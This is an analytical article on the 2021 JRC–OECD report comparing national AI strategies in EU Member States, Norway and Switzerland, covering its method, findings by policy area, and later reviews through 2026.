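# The JRC–OECD report "National strategies on Artificial Intelligence: A European perspective", 2021 edition

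## How the report came about and how it compares countries

*National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), subtitled "A European perspective", compares public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the 27 European Union Member States, Norway and Switzerland. It focuses mainly on national AI strategies, which are government documents that set out a country's aims and planned measures for developing and using AI. Vincent Van Roy and Fiammetta Rossetti wrote the report at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and knowledge service. Their co-authors were Karine Perset and Laura Galindo-Romero of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body through which mostly high-income countries compare their policies.

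The Commission and the OECD published the report jointly, but its four authors present the views in it as their own, not as the official position of either body. About 120 of its roughly 150 pages are reports on individual countries. An eight-page chapter describes what the countries have in common.

### From the 2018 declaration to the 2021 edition

The report grew out of a declaration that 24 Member States (including the United Kingdom, then still a member) and Norway signed on 10 April 2018. They agreed to work together on AI, from research and competitiveness to social, ethical and legal questions. According to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Romania, Greece and Cyprus signed in May and Croatia in July, so Van Roy and colleagues are slightly wrong to write that all Member States signed in April.

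Two weeks after the first signatures, the Commission published a European AI strategy and proposed to draw up a joint plan with the Member States by the end of the year. Officials from the Member States, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission worked on the plan between June and November, and it appeared on 7 December as the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Five Member States already had a national AI strategy by then: Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Commission encouraged the others to have one by mid-2019, with investment figures and a list of measures.

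The details are in an annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A government could also meet the request by adding AI to a broader strategy, such as one on digitalisation, and it could decide on the form, contents and governance of the document. This freedom made the plan easier to accept, but it also meant that the strategies were harder to compare without a separate framework.

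The need for more investment was a large part of the reason for wanting national strategies. The European Commission cited McKinsey estimates of private investment in AI in 2016, which were EUR 12.1–18.6 billion for North America, EUR 6.5–9.7 billion for Asia and EUR 2.4–3.2 billion for Europe. In the annex, it set a target of at least EUR 20 billion in public and private investment for 2018–2020. Investment was then to rise gradually to EUR 20 billion a year over the following decade, of which about EUR 7 billion would be public. The Commission's own research programme provided only EUR 1.5 billion for 2018–2020, so meeting the target for those years depended on governments and companies.

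In February 2019, Agence Europe reported in *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence* (2019) that some countries, including Ireland, seemed likely to miss the deadline.

The Commission and the Member States had also planned to measure results. During 2019 they were to agree on common indicators for the uptake of AI and the success rate of the strategies, with support from AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI in Europe. The JRC set up AI Watch in December 2018 together with DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. A steering group of government representatives has guided AI Watch's work since 2019.

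AI Watch published its first review of the strategies in February 2020. In *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, Van Roy (2020) found that, about eight months after the deadline, 16 of the then 28 Member States had published a strategy. He also built a "policy framework" of five areas and 14 sub-areas to classify each government's measures, and the 2021 edition reused this framework. The first edition was meant to be a summary overview. Van Roy announced that later editions would include benchmarking indicators and an assessment of how far each country had taken the actions of the Coordinated Plan into its own strategy.

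The OECD came to the subject by another route. In May 2019 its Council adopted the OECD AI Principles, and a month later the G20 adopted principles that drew on them. One half of the text describes trustworthy AI through five values-based principles, on matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The other half is addressed to governments. Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata (2021), in *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles*, give its five recommendations as follows:

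1. Invest in AI research and development.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI (data, computing power, software).
3. Shape an enabling policy environment for AI.
4. Build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market.
5. Foster international cooperation for trustworthy AI.

The OECD has since revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* twice, in November 2023 and May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI, according to the Recommendation's background note.

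By then, both organisations were collecting the same kind of information from many of the same governments. The European Commission (2020) announced in February 2020 that they would work together so that AI Watch and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory (the website OECD.AI) would supply consistent and up-to-date information. Their first joint product was the EC-OECD database of national AI policies.

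While the second edition was in preparation, the Commission revised the plan that the whole exercise was meant to support. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) appeared on 21 April 2021, the same day as the proposal for the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The Commission repeated the goal of EUR 20 billion a year and asked the Member States to update their strategies and to inform it of their progress. It also regrouped the joint actions into four sets:

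- enabling conditions for AI, meaning shared policy knowledge, data and computing capacity;
- excellence "from the lab to the market", meaning partnerships, research, testing facilities and funding;
- AI that works for people, meaning skills, rules that create trust, and promotion of the EU's approach abroad;
- leadership in seven sectors: climate and environment, health, robotics, the public sector, law enforcement with migration and asylum, mobility, and agriculture.

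Van Roy and colleagues published the 2021 edition two months later. They summarise the 2021 review in the introduction and cite it throughout, but they state that they follow the same method as in 2020, and their chapters keep the five areas of the first edition. Only the 2022 edition is organised around the four sets. The difference matters when using the 2021 edition to check the 2021 review, because most of the first three sets have a counterpart among the five areas but the seven sectors do not. Measures for the public sector appear under "from the lab to the market", climate and part of health appear in a section of their own, and mobility appears mainly in the discussion of rules for testing automated vehicles.

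### How the authors gathered and checked the information

The work began with public documents: the strategies themselves, action plans, and the websites of ministries and programmes. *EC-OECD monitoring of AI developments* (Desruelle, 2021), a set of JRC slides for the launch of the report, names the second source as the STIP Compass survey, in which governments report on their own science, technology and innovation policy (STIP). The OECD and the Commission run this survey every two years. Officials in ministries and agencies fill in an online questionnaire, and a team at the OECD reviews the answers, as Lopez and Howoldt explain in a description of the survey's data. The OECD prefills the form with a country's previous answers and invites the national contact point, the official responsible for the reply, to validate them and add what is new. This saves governments work and keeps the data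 consistent over time, but it probably also means that an old entry can stay in the data for a while after its programme has wound down.

The survey supplies data to the EC-OECD database, which is the basis for the 2021 edition. In February 2020 the database held more than 300 policies from nearly 60 countries. By the launch webinar on 22 June 2021 it held over 650 policies from more than 60 countries, according to the European Commission's *National AI strategies in Europe* (2021), and the Commission and the OECD had extended it to cover AI in public services, responses to COVID-19, and policies on skills and talent. The OECD has since replaced the database with the Policy Navigator, which covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions.

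Governments fill in a fairly structured form there. A guidance page for contact points, which the OECD last updated in February 2023, gives an idea of the questions, though the form may have looked somewhat different in 2021. Officials report which bodies coordinate AI policy, which initiatives carry out the five OECD recommendations, and which ones deal with ethical problems such as unfairness or lack of transparency. For each initiative, they pick at least one of 25 policy instruments, choosing the nearest if none fits, and answer questions about its budget and whether anyone has evaluated it. If they cannot answer a mandatory question, they may leave it blank and write to the OECD.

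This material formed the basis of a draft report on each country. Government representatives then answered calls for input, commented on the draft, supplied missing information and formally validated the revised text. The report includes information up to 1 June 2021. For countries in the first edition, it is an update covering March 2020 to that date.

According to Van Roy and colleagues, the JRC and the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation collected the policies together, and the JRC analysed them with contributions from the OECD. At the same webinar, the OECD presented its own report, by Galindo-Romero and colleagues. It draws on the same database but covers countries worldwide and uses the OECD's recommendations as its framework, whereas the JRC–OECD report covers Europe and is arranged for looking up individual countries. The OECD report could also draw on 24 case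 studies that experts had discussed in ten online meetings. The two reports share two authors, Perset and Galindo-Romero, and are best read together.

### The five policy areas

Van Roy and colleagues sort every measure that a government reports into one of five areas, whatever the government's own strategy calls it. The table gives the contents of each area, an example from the cross-country chapter, and the closest OECD recommendation. Van Roy and colleagues describe their areas as consistent with the recommendations; the pairings in the last column follow from how the areas and recommendations are defined.

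| Policy area | What belongs in it | Example | Closest OECD recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Formal education, lifelong learning, forecasts of the skills that employers will need | Finland's open online course *Elements of AI* | Build human capacity and prepare for labour market change |
| From the lab to the market | Research, innovation in firms and public services, testing of new applications | Malta's more generous tax credits under its seed investment scheme for innovative AI firms | Invest in AI research and development |
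| Networking | Collaboration between organisations, attracting talent and firms from abroad, promotion and mapping of AI | Poland's map of organisations active in AI | Foster international cooperation (in part) |
| Regulation | Ethical guidelines, legislation, technical standards | Denmark's law of January 2021 on data ethics in its largest companies | Shape an enabling policy environment |
| Infrastructure | Collection, use and sharing of data; computing and telecommunications | Portugal's plan to become an advanced computing economy by 2030 | Foster a digital ecosystem for AI |

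Four of the pairs fit well, and the weak one is networking. The OECD's fifth recommendation concerns cooperation between countries on trustworthy AI, and the networking area includes some of this, such as membership of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. But most of the policies in that area are domestic or even competitive, such as innovation hubs, publicity campaigns, and visas meant to draw researchers and start-ups away from other places. Joint research across borders appears instead under "from the lab to the market".

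The areas also overlap. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting for testing a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules temporarily eased. It could count as a way of testing products or as a way of adapting the law. In the 2020 framework, Van Roy put "innovation sandboxes" under "from the lab to the market". The cross-country chapter of the 2021 edition treats sandboxes under regulation, yet for the German ones it refers readers to the part of the German country report that deals with the lab and the market. Likewise, the cross-country chapter discusses Denmark's platform for Danish-language resources as support for innovation, while the Danish country report puts it under infrastructure. These overlaps could mislead someone who counts the entries in each area to judge a country's priorities, though they don't hinder a reader who only wants to find out what Denmark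 is doing.

The 2021 edition adds to the five areas a section on "societal challenges", which covers climate change, the environment and the COVID-19 pandemic. The examples range from a German funding programme for AI in environmental and climate protection to Suve, an Estonian chatbot that answered questions about the virus. The choice of topics reflects the time, when the Commission had just strengthened the actions on environment and health in its 2021 review and governments were drawing up plans for the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which earmarked 20 per cent of its money for digital purposes. The section overlaps with the five areas, since a research grant for climate models could also be listed under "from the lab to the market".

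The other additions since 2020 are the cross-country chapter and the reports on Norway and Switzerland, which the report calls Associated Countries. Both had helped to prepare the Coordinated Plan. The United Kingdom, which was included in the first edition because that edition described 2019, is no longer covered.

### What the method can and cannot show

The report was meant to help policymakers compare their strategy with those of other countries and find partners, and to support the monitoring of the Coordinated Plan. The method works for the first purpose. An official who wants to know which governments fund AI start-ups or have set up a national data portal will find names and links, in a fixed order, in a text that those governments have approved.

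Monitoring is harder, because almost everything in the report comes from the governments it describes. They supplied much of the information, validated the country reports, and had representatives on the steering group that oversaw AI Watch's work, including this report. Their validation is good at catching a wrong date or an outdated programme name, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a programme that exists mainly on paper. The procedure doesn't require an outsider to check spending records or ask the firms and schools that a measure was supposed to reach. Gaps are also hard to interpret, because few entries under a heading may mean that the government is doing little or that its official had little time for questionnaires.

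The cross-country chapter also presents plans alongside achievements. Hungary's market place for data and Slovenia's platform for good practices were still intentions in June 2021. The report says so, but uses them to illustrate a trend in the same way as laws already in force. It only occasionally gives a figure for what a measure produced. The best is for the course *Elements of AI*. Finland had aimed to train 1 per cent of its population, and the course attracted more than 100,000 participants, over 2 per cent. This figure counts everyone who took part, so it doesn't show how many finished the course or what they did with it afterwards.

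Budgets cover different things from country to country, and sometimes even within one country. In the Belgian report, the Flemish action plan has EUR 32 million a year, which the government splits between use in companies, basic research and supporting measures such as training. The Walloon programme has EUR 18 million a year, but that sum also pays for "industry 4.0" and the region's general digital strategy. Adding up such figures would not show how close Europe was to its EUR 20 billion target. To measure that, the Commission and the OECD later developed a separate method of estimating public and private investment, which the Commission intends to use in a planned AI Observatory (European Commission, 2026).

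The cross-country chapter does not score or rank countries either. It describes policies, gives examples and generalises with words like "most", "many" and "several", usually without a count. It calls some policies good practices without stating what criteria they met. The benchmarking indicators that Van Roy had announced in 2020 are missing. There is a case for this restraint, because a ranking built on self-reported entries would have favoured governments that listed more policies, and governments might have been less forthcoming if they had expected a grade. The OECD later presented an index that tracks countries' progress on its five recommendations.

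Van Roy and colleagues call the report a starting point for identifying policies. They write that "deep dives" into the content and implementation of policies in each country are still needed to assess the policies' economic and social effects.

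## What the report found across countries in June 2021

### Which countries had a strategy

By 1 June 2021, 20 of the 27 Member States had adopted a national AI strategy, as had Norway. Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Romania were still drafting theirs, and Switzerland did not intend to write one. Van Roy and colleagues write at one point that eight Member States had final drafts, but they list only these seven, which together with the 20 adopters make 27.

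| Year | Countries, with month of first publication |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Finland (October) |
| 2018 | France (March), Sweden (May), Germany (November) |
| 2019 | Denmark and Lithuania (March), Czech Republic and Luxembourg (May), Portugal (June), Estonia and Slovakia (July), Malta and the Netherlands (October) |
| 2020 | Cyprus and Norway (January), Latvia (February), Hungary (September), Bulgaria, Poland and Spain (December) |
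| 2021 | Slovenia (May) |

Only nine of the 27 EU member states had published an AI strategy by the end of June 2019, roughly the deadline the Commission had suggested. Fifteen had done so by February 2020, when the first edition came out, and five more followed over the next 15 months.

Finland, Germany and Cyprus had also revised their strategies by June 2021. Finland started a programme in November 2020 to spread AI among companies, especially smaller ones. Germany raised its planned public investment from EUR 3 billion to EUR 5 billion, and Cyprus invited bids to write an action plan for following up its strategy.

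The seven countries without a strategy were at different stages, although the report places them all in the "final drafting phase". Austria had a finished text in political consultation, and Italy had put a draft out for public comment in October 2020. Croatia had a first draft. Romania had endorsed an EU-funded project to create a policy framework, but its country report doesn't mention a draft. All seven reportedly intended to publish before the end of 2021, which looks optimistic for Romania.

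Van Roy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all Member States and both Associated Countries have "ambitious plans" for AI, and Desruelle repeated this on a slide at the launch. They don't explain what would make a plan unambitious. The findings on specific kinds of policy are more informative.

### Human capital

Every government was supporting reforms to bring AI into education. In primary and secondary schools, the reforms typically added courses on computing, digital literacy and AI, often with others on critical thinking, problem solving and communication. At universities, governments supported science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and new degree programmes in AI-related fields. Most countries were also training teachers to work with the technology. The report gives results for few countries, including Denmark, where the STEM intake rose by 9 per cent, or 1,380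 places, in the summer of 2020 after the government paid for extra study places.

Several countries, including Malta and Switzerland, had a separate strategy for AI skills. Malta's came from a single institution, the Malta College of Arts, Science & Technology, which planned how to bring AI into higher education between 2020 and 2025. Switzerland had a government strategy on AI in education, even though it did not want a national AI strategy.

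For adults, the usual measures were online courses and training at work. Hungary planned to teach 100,000 people the basics of AI and to reach a million through exhibitions and online material. Finland estimated that about a million of its people would need retraining, and proposed an account or voucher that everyone of working age could spend on courses. Fewer governments had begun to study which skills employers would need. Germany opened an observatory in March 2020 to follow the effects of AI on work and society, and Sweden ran a pilot project on the skills needed to use new technologies.

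The best-known course is Finland's *Elements of AI*, which the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor created in 2018. A basic part explains what AI is, and a more advanced part covers AI methods. The target of 1 per cent of the population was about 54,000 people, according to the University of Helsinki's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI*. Nearly 90,000 people from 80 countries enrolled in the first four months. The figure of over 2 per cent for Finland probably does not include participants from abroad, because the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans* gives the same share for Finland alone, with Croatia in second place.

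A bigger problem is that most people who enrol do not finish. The University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in 22 EU countries* reports 244,902 enrolments across the EU and a completion rate of 15.9 per cent, or about 39,000 people. If Finns completed the course at the same rate, only about 16,000 of the first 100,000 participants finished it. Finland would then have missed its target by a wide margin, if the target was for people to learn the basics and not just sign up. The course was still very popular for a national education project. It later passed one million participants worldwide, according to the Finnish Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people*, and the course's website, Elements of AI, now reports over 1.8 million.

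### From the lab to the market

A large majority of the countries had a national centre for AI research or were setting one up. Germany had six such centres, and France had several interdisciplinary institutes. Denmark opened a centre in 2020 for research on AI, big data, connected devices and IT security. Other centres were more specialised. A Hungarian laboratory worked on autonomous road vehicles, aircraft and mobile robots, and a Polish centre worked on the cyber security of AI systems.

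To help companies turn research into products, governments could use long-standing funding schemes such as innovation vouchers, seed capital and venture capital. Many added schemes specifically for AI, but Van Roy and colleagues name only Belgium, Malta and Sweden as having dedicated AI programmes for young companies. Finland had an accelerator to help companies of any age bring AI experiments into production, and Cyprus and Hungary planned something similar.

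The Belgian programmes, which are Walloon rather than national, show how such support can work. In the first, Start AI, an expert coaches a company for three days, helps it find uses for AI and estimate the return, and draws up a plan. More than 60 companies had taken part. The second, Tremplin AI, pays for proofs of concept, small trials that test whether an idea works. It was supporting 19 trials by single firms and eight by groups of firms. A third programme, started in April 2021, helps companies bring a working product to market. The number of companies that complete all three stages would be a good measure of success, but in June 2021 it was too early to measure this.

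Governments most often named manufacturing, agriculture, healthcare, transport and energy as priority sectors. These cover so much of the economy that it is hard to tell from the list what a government would give up to pursue them. Some of the plans for these sectors were more specific, such as Hungary's aim to equip its main roads for self-driving vehicles by 2025.

Language technology is a more distinctive priority. The report lists Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain as supporting it, partly so that people can talk to public services through virtual assistants. Companies have less reason to build such tools for a language with few speakers, which may be why small countries are well represented. Denmark's platform for language resources, which opened in June 2020, holds descriptions of existing resources. The government planned to add a central register of words and a collection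 of transcribed speech. Spanish has more speakers, and Spain's project aims to promote its use in the digital world.

The list of five is incomplete. According to the country reports, Hungary was collecting written and spoken Hungarian to train software for administrative procedures, and Malta planned to invest in resources for Maltese. The countries named in the cross-country chapter are generally better read as examples than as complete lists.

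Most countries were also trying to get AI into public administration through pilot projects, public procurement and the exchange of good practices. In Estonia, the state ordered basic components, such as speech recognition software, and made them available to everyone. Each public body could then train them further on its own data without having to buy the whole system again. Five components were available by 2021, including machine translation and speech synthesis. In Denmark, the national government, regions and municipalities agreed between 2019 and 2021 to run 28 "signature projects" on AI in areas such as healthcare, employment and climate.

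### Networking

All the countries supported digital innovation hubs, which help companies, especially smaller ones, adopt digital technology. Luxembourg's hub specialises in AI and digital infrastructure, and one in Latvia specialises in robotics and automation. Estonia's hub for AI and robotics, due to open in June 2021, was to serve small and medium-sized firms for free.

Most countries also used social media and public events to raise awareness of AI. Malta set aside EUR 1 million a year for this, a large sum for a country of its size.

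Maps of who works on AI were less common, though Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Poland and Spain had them. The Czech Ministry of Industry and Trade worked with business and AI organisations to prepare an interactive website that shows companies, universities and other institutions. Finland's accelerator keeps a list of the country's top AI companies. Such maps are cheap and can help a company find a research partner, but they need regular updates.

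Many countries wanted to attract researchers and entrepreneurs from abroad. The cross-country chapter lists the Czech Republic, Finland, Italy, Malta, Portugal and Spain as countries that were making entry easier through start-up visas or faster procedures. Malta had a simplified procedure for founders from outside the EU and their families, a fast track for highly specialised employees, and a temporary tax break for people in jobs that local workers could not fill. According to the country report, the Czech government was still planning its measures, which were to issue permits to researchers and their families faster and let researchers stay for nine months after a contract ended to look for another job in the country.

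So governments were competing for the same people while cooperating in international bodies. Seven Member States belonged to the Global Partnership on AI in May 2021: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia and Spain.

### Regulation

Plans and results are hardest to tell apart in regulation. Van Roy and colleagues write in the executive summary that most governments are adopting new legislative frameworks for AI, but in the chapter itself they write more cautiously that countries are starting to develop rules for particular sectors. Many governments were also waiting for EU rules, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act only in April. Estonia did not plan a separate AI law and intended to amend its law on administrative procedure instead.

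Many countries had an ethics committee or council. These bodies mostly gave advice. Denmark's Data Ethics Council, set up in May 2019, made recommendations on how companies and the public sector use data. Slovakia's committee on the ethics and regulation of AI was also an independent advisory body. Malta wanted its committee to oversee the country's ethical framework for AI and monitor how well it worked.

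Certificates and quality labels were rarer. Malta had developed a certification scheme under its Digital Innovation Authority. Developers who apply and pass can show customers that their systems were built in an ethical, transparent and socially responsible way. The certificate's value depends on how strict the assessment is and whether customers care about it. The report has no figures on how many systems had passed. Van Roy and colleagues write that Denmark and Germany had adopted similar labels, but the Danish country report describes a seal for cyber security and data ethics that was due to launch later in 2021. The Czech Republic, Italy, Lithuania and Spain were considering their own labels.

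Denmark's data ethics law, which amends the rules on annual financial statements, was already in force. A large company with a data ethics policy has to report on how it complies with that policy, and one without a policy has to explain why. The law doesn't require companies to have a policy, but it makes the absence of one visible to investors and journalists, much as Danish rules on corporate social responsibility already did.

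Amsterdam and Helsinki took another approach to transparency by opening public registers that show how each city uses algorithms. In September 2020 they published a white paper to encourage other governments to do the same. These are city projects, so they are weak evidence of what the Netherlands and Finland were doing nationally. But they address a basic problem, since residents can hardly object to an algorithm they don't know the city uses.

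The clearest examples of new law are rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads. Belgium has allowed such tests under restricted conditions since a royal decree of March 2018. Denmark changed its road traffic law in May 2017, and companies there must apply to the transport ministry for a permit. The Netherlands went further in July 2019 by allowing tests without a driver in the vehicle, under certain conditions. On this topic, the cross-country chapter names Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany, Lithuania and Spain, but not Denmark or the Netherlands. The Czech country report, however, mentions only that a committee will analyse the existing rules for autonomous cars.

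Some governments were also working on rules for data and automated decisions. Norway was preparing changes to its law on health registers to clarify when patient data may be used and when patients must consent. Finland and Portugal were developing rules on automated decision-making, including who is liable when a decision goes wrong.

### Infrastructure

Countries had most in common on infrastructure. All 29 had open data portals, which give free access to public administration data for reuse. Belgium's federal portal, for example, offers about 15,000 datasets. All the countries also supported secure data storage, high-performance computing, fast broadband and data analysis software. It is hard to tell how much of this was AI policy, because governments would have wanted broadband and open data anyway.

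Several Member States had a separate data strategy. Germany's aimed to improve access to data, promote its responsible use, increase data skills in society, and create a culture of sharing. Spain included its data policy in a broader digital agenda. Several countries had also appointed chief data officers or set up bodies to coordinate the use of public data. Estonia wanted chief data officers in various ministries, and perhaps eventually in all of them.

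Hungary's planned data marketplace went beyond public data. It would start with non-personal data, then create commercial opportunities for data that include personal information, and finally connect to data markets abroad. The second step is the most sensitive, and the government was working on rules for the sale of data at the same time.

On computing power, many strategies refer to the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. EuroHPC had announced eight sites: Sofia, Ostrava, Kajaani in Finland, Bologna, Bissen in Luxembourg, Minho in Portugal, Maribor and Barcelona. Italy was to host one although it had not yet adopted an AI strategy. Slovenia made its national supercomputing infrastructure free for all researchers working in the country. Computing time is expensive, and university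 groups without it may be unable to train large AI models.

Some countries were adding national supercomputers. Portugal installed one at the University of Évora in 2021 with a peak performance of 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion calculations per second. Hungary aimed for a national capacity of 5 petaflops from 2022.

### Climate change and COVID-19

On climate and the environment, governments mainly funded research and opened up data. Germany's EUR 40 million programme supports applied projects in areas such as energy efficiency, biodiversity and water management, and Lithuania and Sweden had issued calls for proposals. The Dutch and Latvian weather services gave access to their data, and Irish researchers used a national computing centre to forecast floods and renewable energy. Greece and Romania had no climate initiatives to report, and few countries taught students how to apply AI to environmental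 problems. For COVID-19, countries funded research, held hackathons, shared data and introduced chatbots, and supercomputers in Italy, Spain and Germany helped in the search for drugs. Not all of the pandemic examples are government AI policies. Denmark's EUR 20 million was for coronavirus research in general, and only part of it went to projects that used AI. The Austrian entry includes a map of disrupted supply chains, which is a start-up's product rather than a government policy.

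### Visions and action plans

Van Roy and colleagues emphasise that some strategies are high-level documents that set out a vision and a range of initiatives, while others, such as those of Bulgaria, Estonia and Hungary, are action plans with milestones and time frames.

Estonia fits this description well. Its strategy covers 2019 to 2021 and gives objectives, deadlines and cost estimates for its measures. Hungary's strategy has goals up to 2030, an action plan up to 2025 and targets that an outsider could check, including up to 300 AI researchers with doctorates, at least 15 collaborations in international research projects and at least 1,000 data reuse agreements. Bulgaria is a doubtful example because, although its strategy runs to 2030 and contains many proposals, a working group still had to write the roadmap that would assign them to institutions and set expected results and indicators.

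Slovakia made AI part of a wider digital strategy, as the Coordinated Plan allowed. It had a long-term strategy for digital transformation up to 2030 and an action plan for 2019–2022. Support for AI was one of the action plan's four aims, and the others concerned schools, the data economy and public administration's use of data. Slovakia counted as one of the 20 Member States with a national AI strategy, although its government had not yet worked out how much of the funding would go to AI.

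## Gaps in the strategies and what later reviews found, 2021 to 2026

Van Roy and colleagues mention four gaps in the strategies in passing, but do not devote a chapter to them. Policies on broader labour-market trends were "at a very early stage of development". Regulatory sandboxes for AI were "still at an embryonic stage in most countries". Hardly any education programmes combined AI with environmental problems. There was also little evidence on implementation and impact, so they called for "deep dives".

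### The later reviews

Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues (2022) wrote the next edition for the JRC, this time without the OECD. They read the national strategies, related plans on subjects such as data and cloud computing, and the 24 national recovery plans adopted by then. They compared the countries in tables based on the goals of the 2021 review of the Coordinated Plan. They counted a mention of AI in a recovery plan only if it came with a policy action, a budget or at least a commitment. National contact points commented on a complete draft, and the overview of strategies is current to 1 February 2022. The tables make this edition much better than its predecessor for counting policies, but many combine plans with existing policies, and some leave out countries without a strategy.

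The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, published its Special Report 08/2024 on 29 May 2024. The auditors mainly examined how well the Commission had coordinated AI policy with the Member States and monitored investment. They also surveyed the authorities responsible for AI policy in all 27 countries.

The most detailed review is the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, released on 10 November 2025. The OECD did desk research, surveyed governments between July and October 2024, and held group interviews between September and December. All 27 governments answered the survey and 23 took part in interviews, where OECD staff could ask about gaps and inconsistencies in the answers. The governments then validated the notes on their countries. Estonia has no full note because its survey response contained too little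 information.

The Commission funded this review and cooperated on it, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. Like the 2021 edition, the review relies mostly on governments' own reports, though the interviews make it somewhat more reliable. Its figures are as of December 2024, with a few updates from 2025, so most are now almost two years old.

The second volume of the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 10 February 2026, looks at how far organisations in agriculture, health, manufacturing and mobility are using AI. It draws on published research, interviews and workshops.

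### Which countries still lacked a strategy

| Date | Source | Member States with a strategy | Member States without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Van Roy and colleagues | 20 | Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Romania |
| February 2022 | Jorge Ricart and colleagues | 23 | Belgium, Croatia, Greece, Romania |
| May 2024 | European Court of Auditors | 23 | Four |
| December 2024 | OECD | 24 | Croatia, Greece, Slovakia |

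The last figure is below the 25 expected after Belgium published a strategy in 2022 and Romania in 2024, because Slovakia was no longer counted. Slovakia had not withdrawn anything. The JRC had counted its wider digital strategy, whereas the OECD found that the government was still developing a dedicated AI strategy from its existing documents. The auditors' four countries could be the same four as in 2022, if they used the older count. They could also be Croatia, Greece, Romania and Slovakia, if the auditors already applied the stricter definition and Romania had not yet published its strategy.

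The line between having and not having a strategy is also rather arbitrary. Greece adopted a "blueprint" for AI in 2024 but counts as having no strategy. Latvia counts as having one, although the OECD's table describes its 2020 document as outdated. Finland and the Netherlands have moved much of their AI policy into broader digital strategies.

It may be more useful to ask which countries have a current strategy. Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Spain all revised or supplemented theirs in 2024. Eight other countries were working on updates, and Sweden was preparing a new strategy. About half of the governments told the OECD that generative AI, which a government writing its strategy in 2019 could hardly have anticipated, had influenced their recent changes.

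### Labour markets

By February 2022, every national strategy had a section on skills, but only a few set out how the government would assess whether its skills policies worked. Germany already had an observatory for AI and the labour market, and Poland was planning one.

Training has expanded since then. According to the OECD, at least 14 Member States had national strategies for adult learning or digital skills with AI literacy as a key part, and 12 had structured training schemes specifically on AI. These figures are weaker evidence on whether governments are anticipating changes in the labour market as well as responding to them, which was the gap Van Roy and colleagues named. Relatively few governments systematically monitor AI courses and the number of graduates, so it is hard to judge whether a country is training enough people.

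Governments have also paid much more attention to universities than to other employers. The OECD found that about a quarter of the Member States had programmes to attract or keep AI researchers and postgraduates, but only one reported helping non-academic institutions to recruit AI professionals. But it also found that organisations in all four sectors covered by the second volume struggled to find people who understood both AI and their sector's work. Smaller organisations had the most trouble because they often cannot keep specialists whom larger ones also want.

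### Regulatory sandboxes

Several governments had announced AI sandboxes by June 2021, but most had done little more than announce them. Italy was an exception, with its Sperimentazione Italia scheme for controlled experiments with innovative products, including AI.

Eight months later, Jorge Ricart and colleagues listed 14 countries that had sandboxes or planned them, which they called roughly half. The 14 include Norway, so 13 are Member States, though they also mention the Belgian region of Flanders. The count doesn't show how many sandboxes were open, and it includes some for technologies other than AI. Malta launched one for AI and other digital technologies in May 2021. Portugal had created "free zones for technology", where companies can test products in real or nearly real conditions under adapted rules. Some governments hoped sandboxes would give companies legal certainty, and Estonia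 also wanted to attract international investors.

When the 2022 edition came out, each government could decide whether to have a sandbox. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, requires every Member State to set up at least one for AI, alone or with other countries. The number of countries with a sandbox will therefore matter less than how many companies get in, how long they wait, and whether regulators change their guidance because of what they learn.

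Test environments other than sandboxes have also taken time. Jorge Ricart and colleagues found that 26 countries had AI test facilities or had committed to creating them, but most of these were still commitments. In 2024, the auditors criticised EU-funded test facilities for being slow to start. Later that year, nearly half of the Member States told the OECD that they provided support for testing and experimentation. In the second volume, the OECD still recommends making safe test environments more available and easier to use, partly because companies find it hard to work out how the AI Act fits with data protection law and medical device rules.

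### Teaching about AI and the environment

The claim about environmental education rests on a JRC study of advanced digital skills in 2019–20. Among 1,032 AI education programmes, the study found only one with a combined focus on AI and the environment. This probably understates the amount of teaching, because an ecology degree with a machine learning course might not count as an AI programme. Even so, one programme is very few for a subject that so many governments called a priority.

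The OECD's overview has no comparable figure. It reports that universities are bringing AI into fields such as the humanities, business and governance, which suggests that mixed programmes have become more common. Few governments monitor AI courses systematically, so it is hard to tell whether AI is also being added to environmental subjects.

The use of AI for environmental purposes is better documented. In 2022, 17 countries were planning or carrying out policies on AI for sustainability. The OECD writes that 15 Member States had introduced such initiatives by the end of 2024, on subjects such as energy efficiency, waste and disaster resilience. But its summary table gives the share as more than two-thirds, which would be at least 19 states. The two figures may be based on different definitions. Neither measures whether students are learning to run such projects.

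### Implementation and impact

The OECD's country notes are the closest so far to the "deep dives" that Van Roy and colleagues wanted. They summarise what each government has done, but there is still little evidence of the results. More than half of the Member States told the OECD that they had evaluated their strategies, but relatively few had published the findings, and few had used outside evaluators. Malta, for example, carried out an impact assessment but did not publish the findings.

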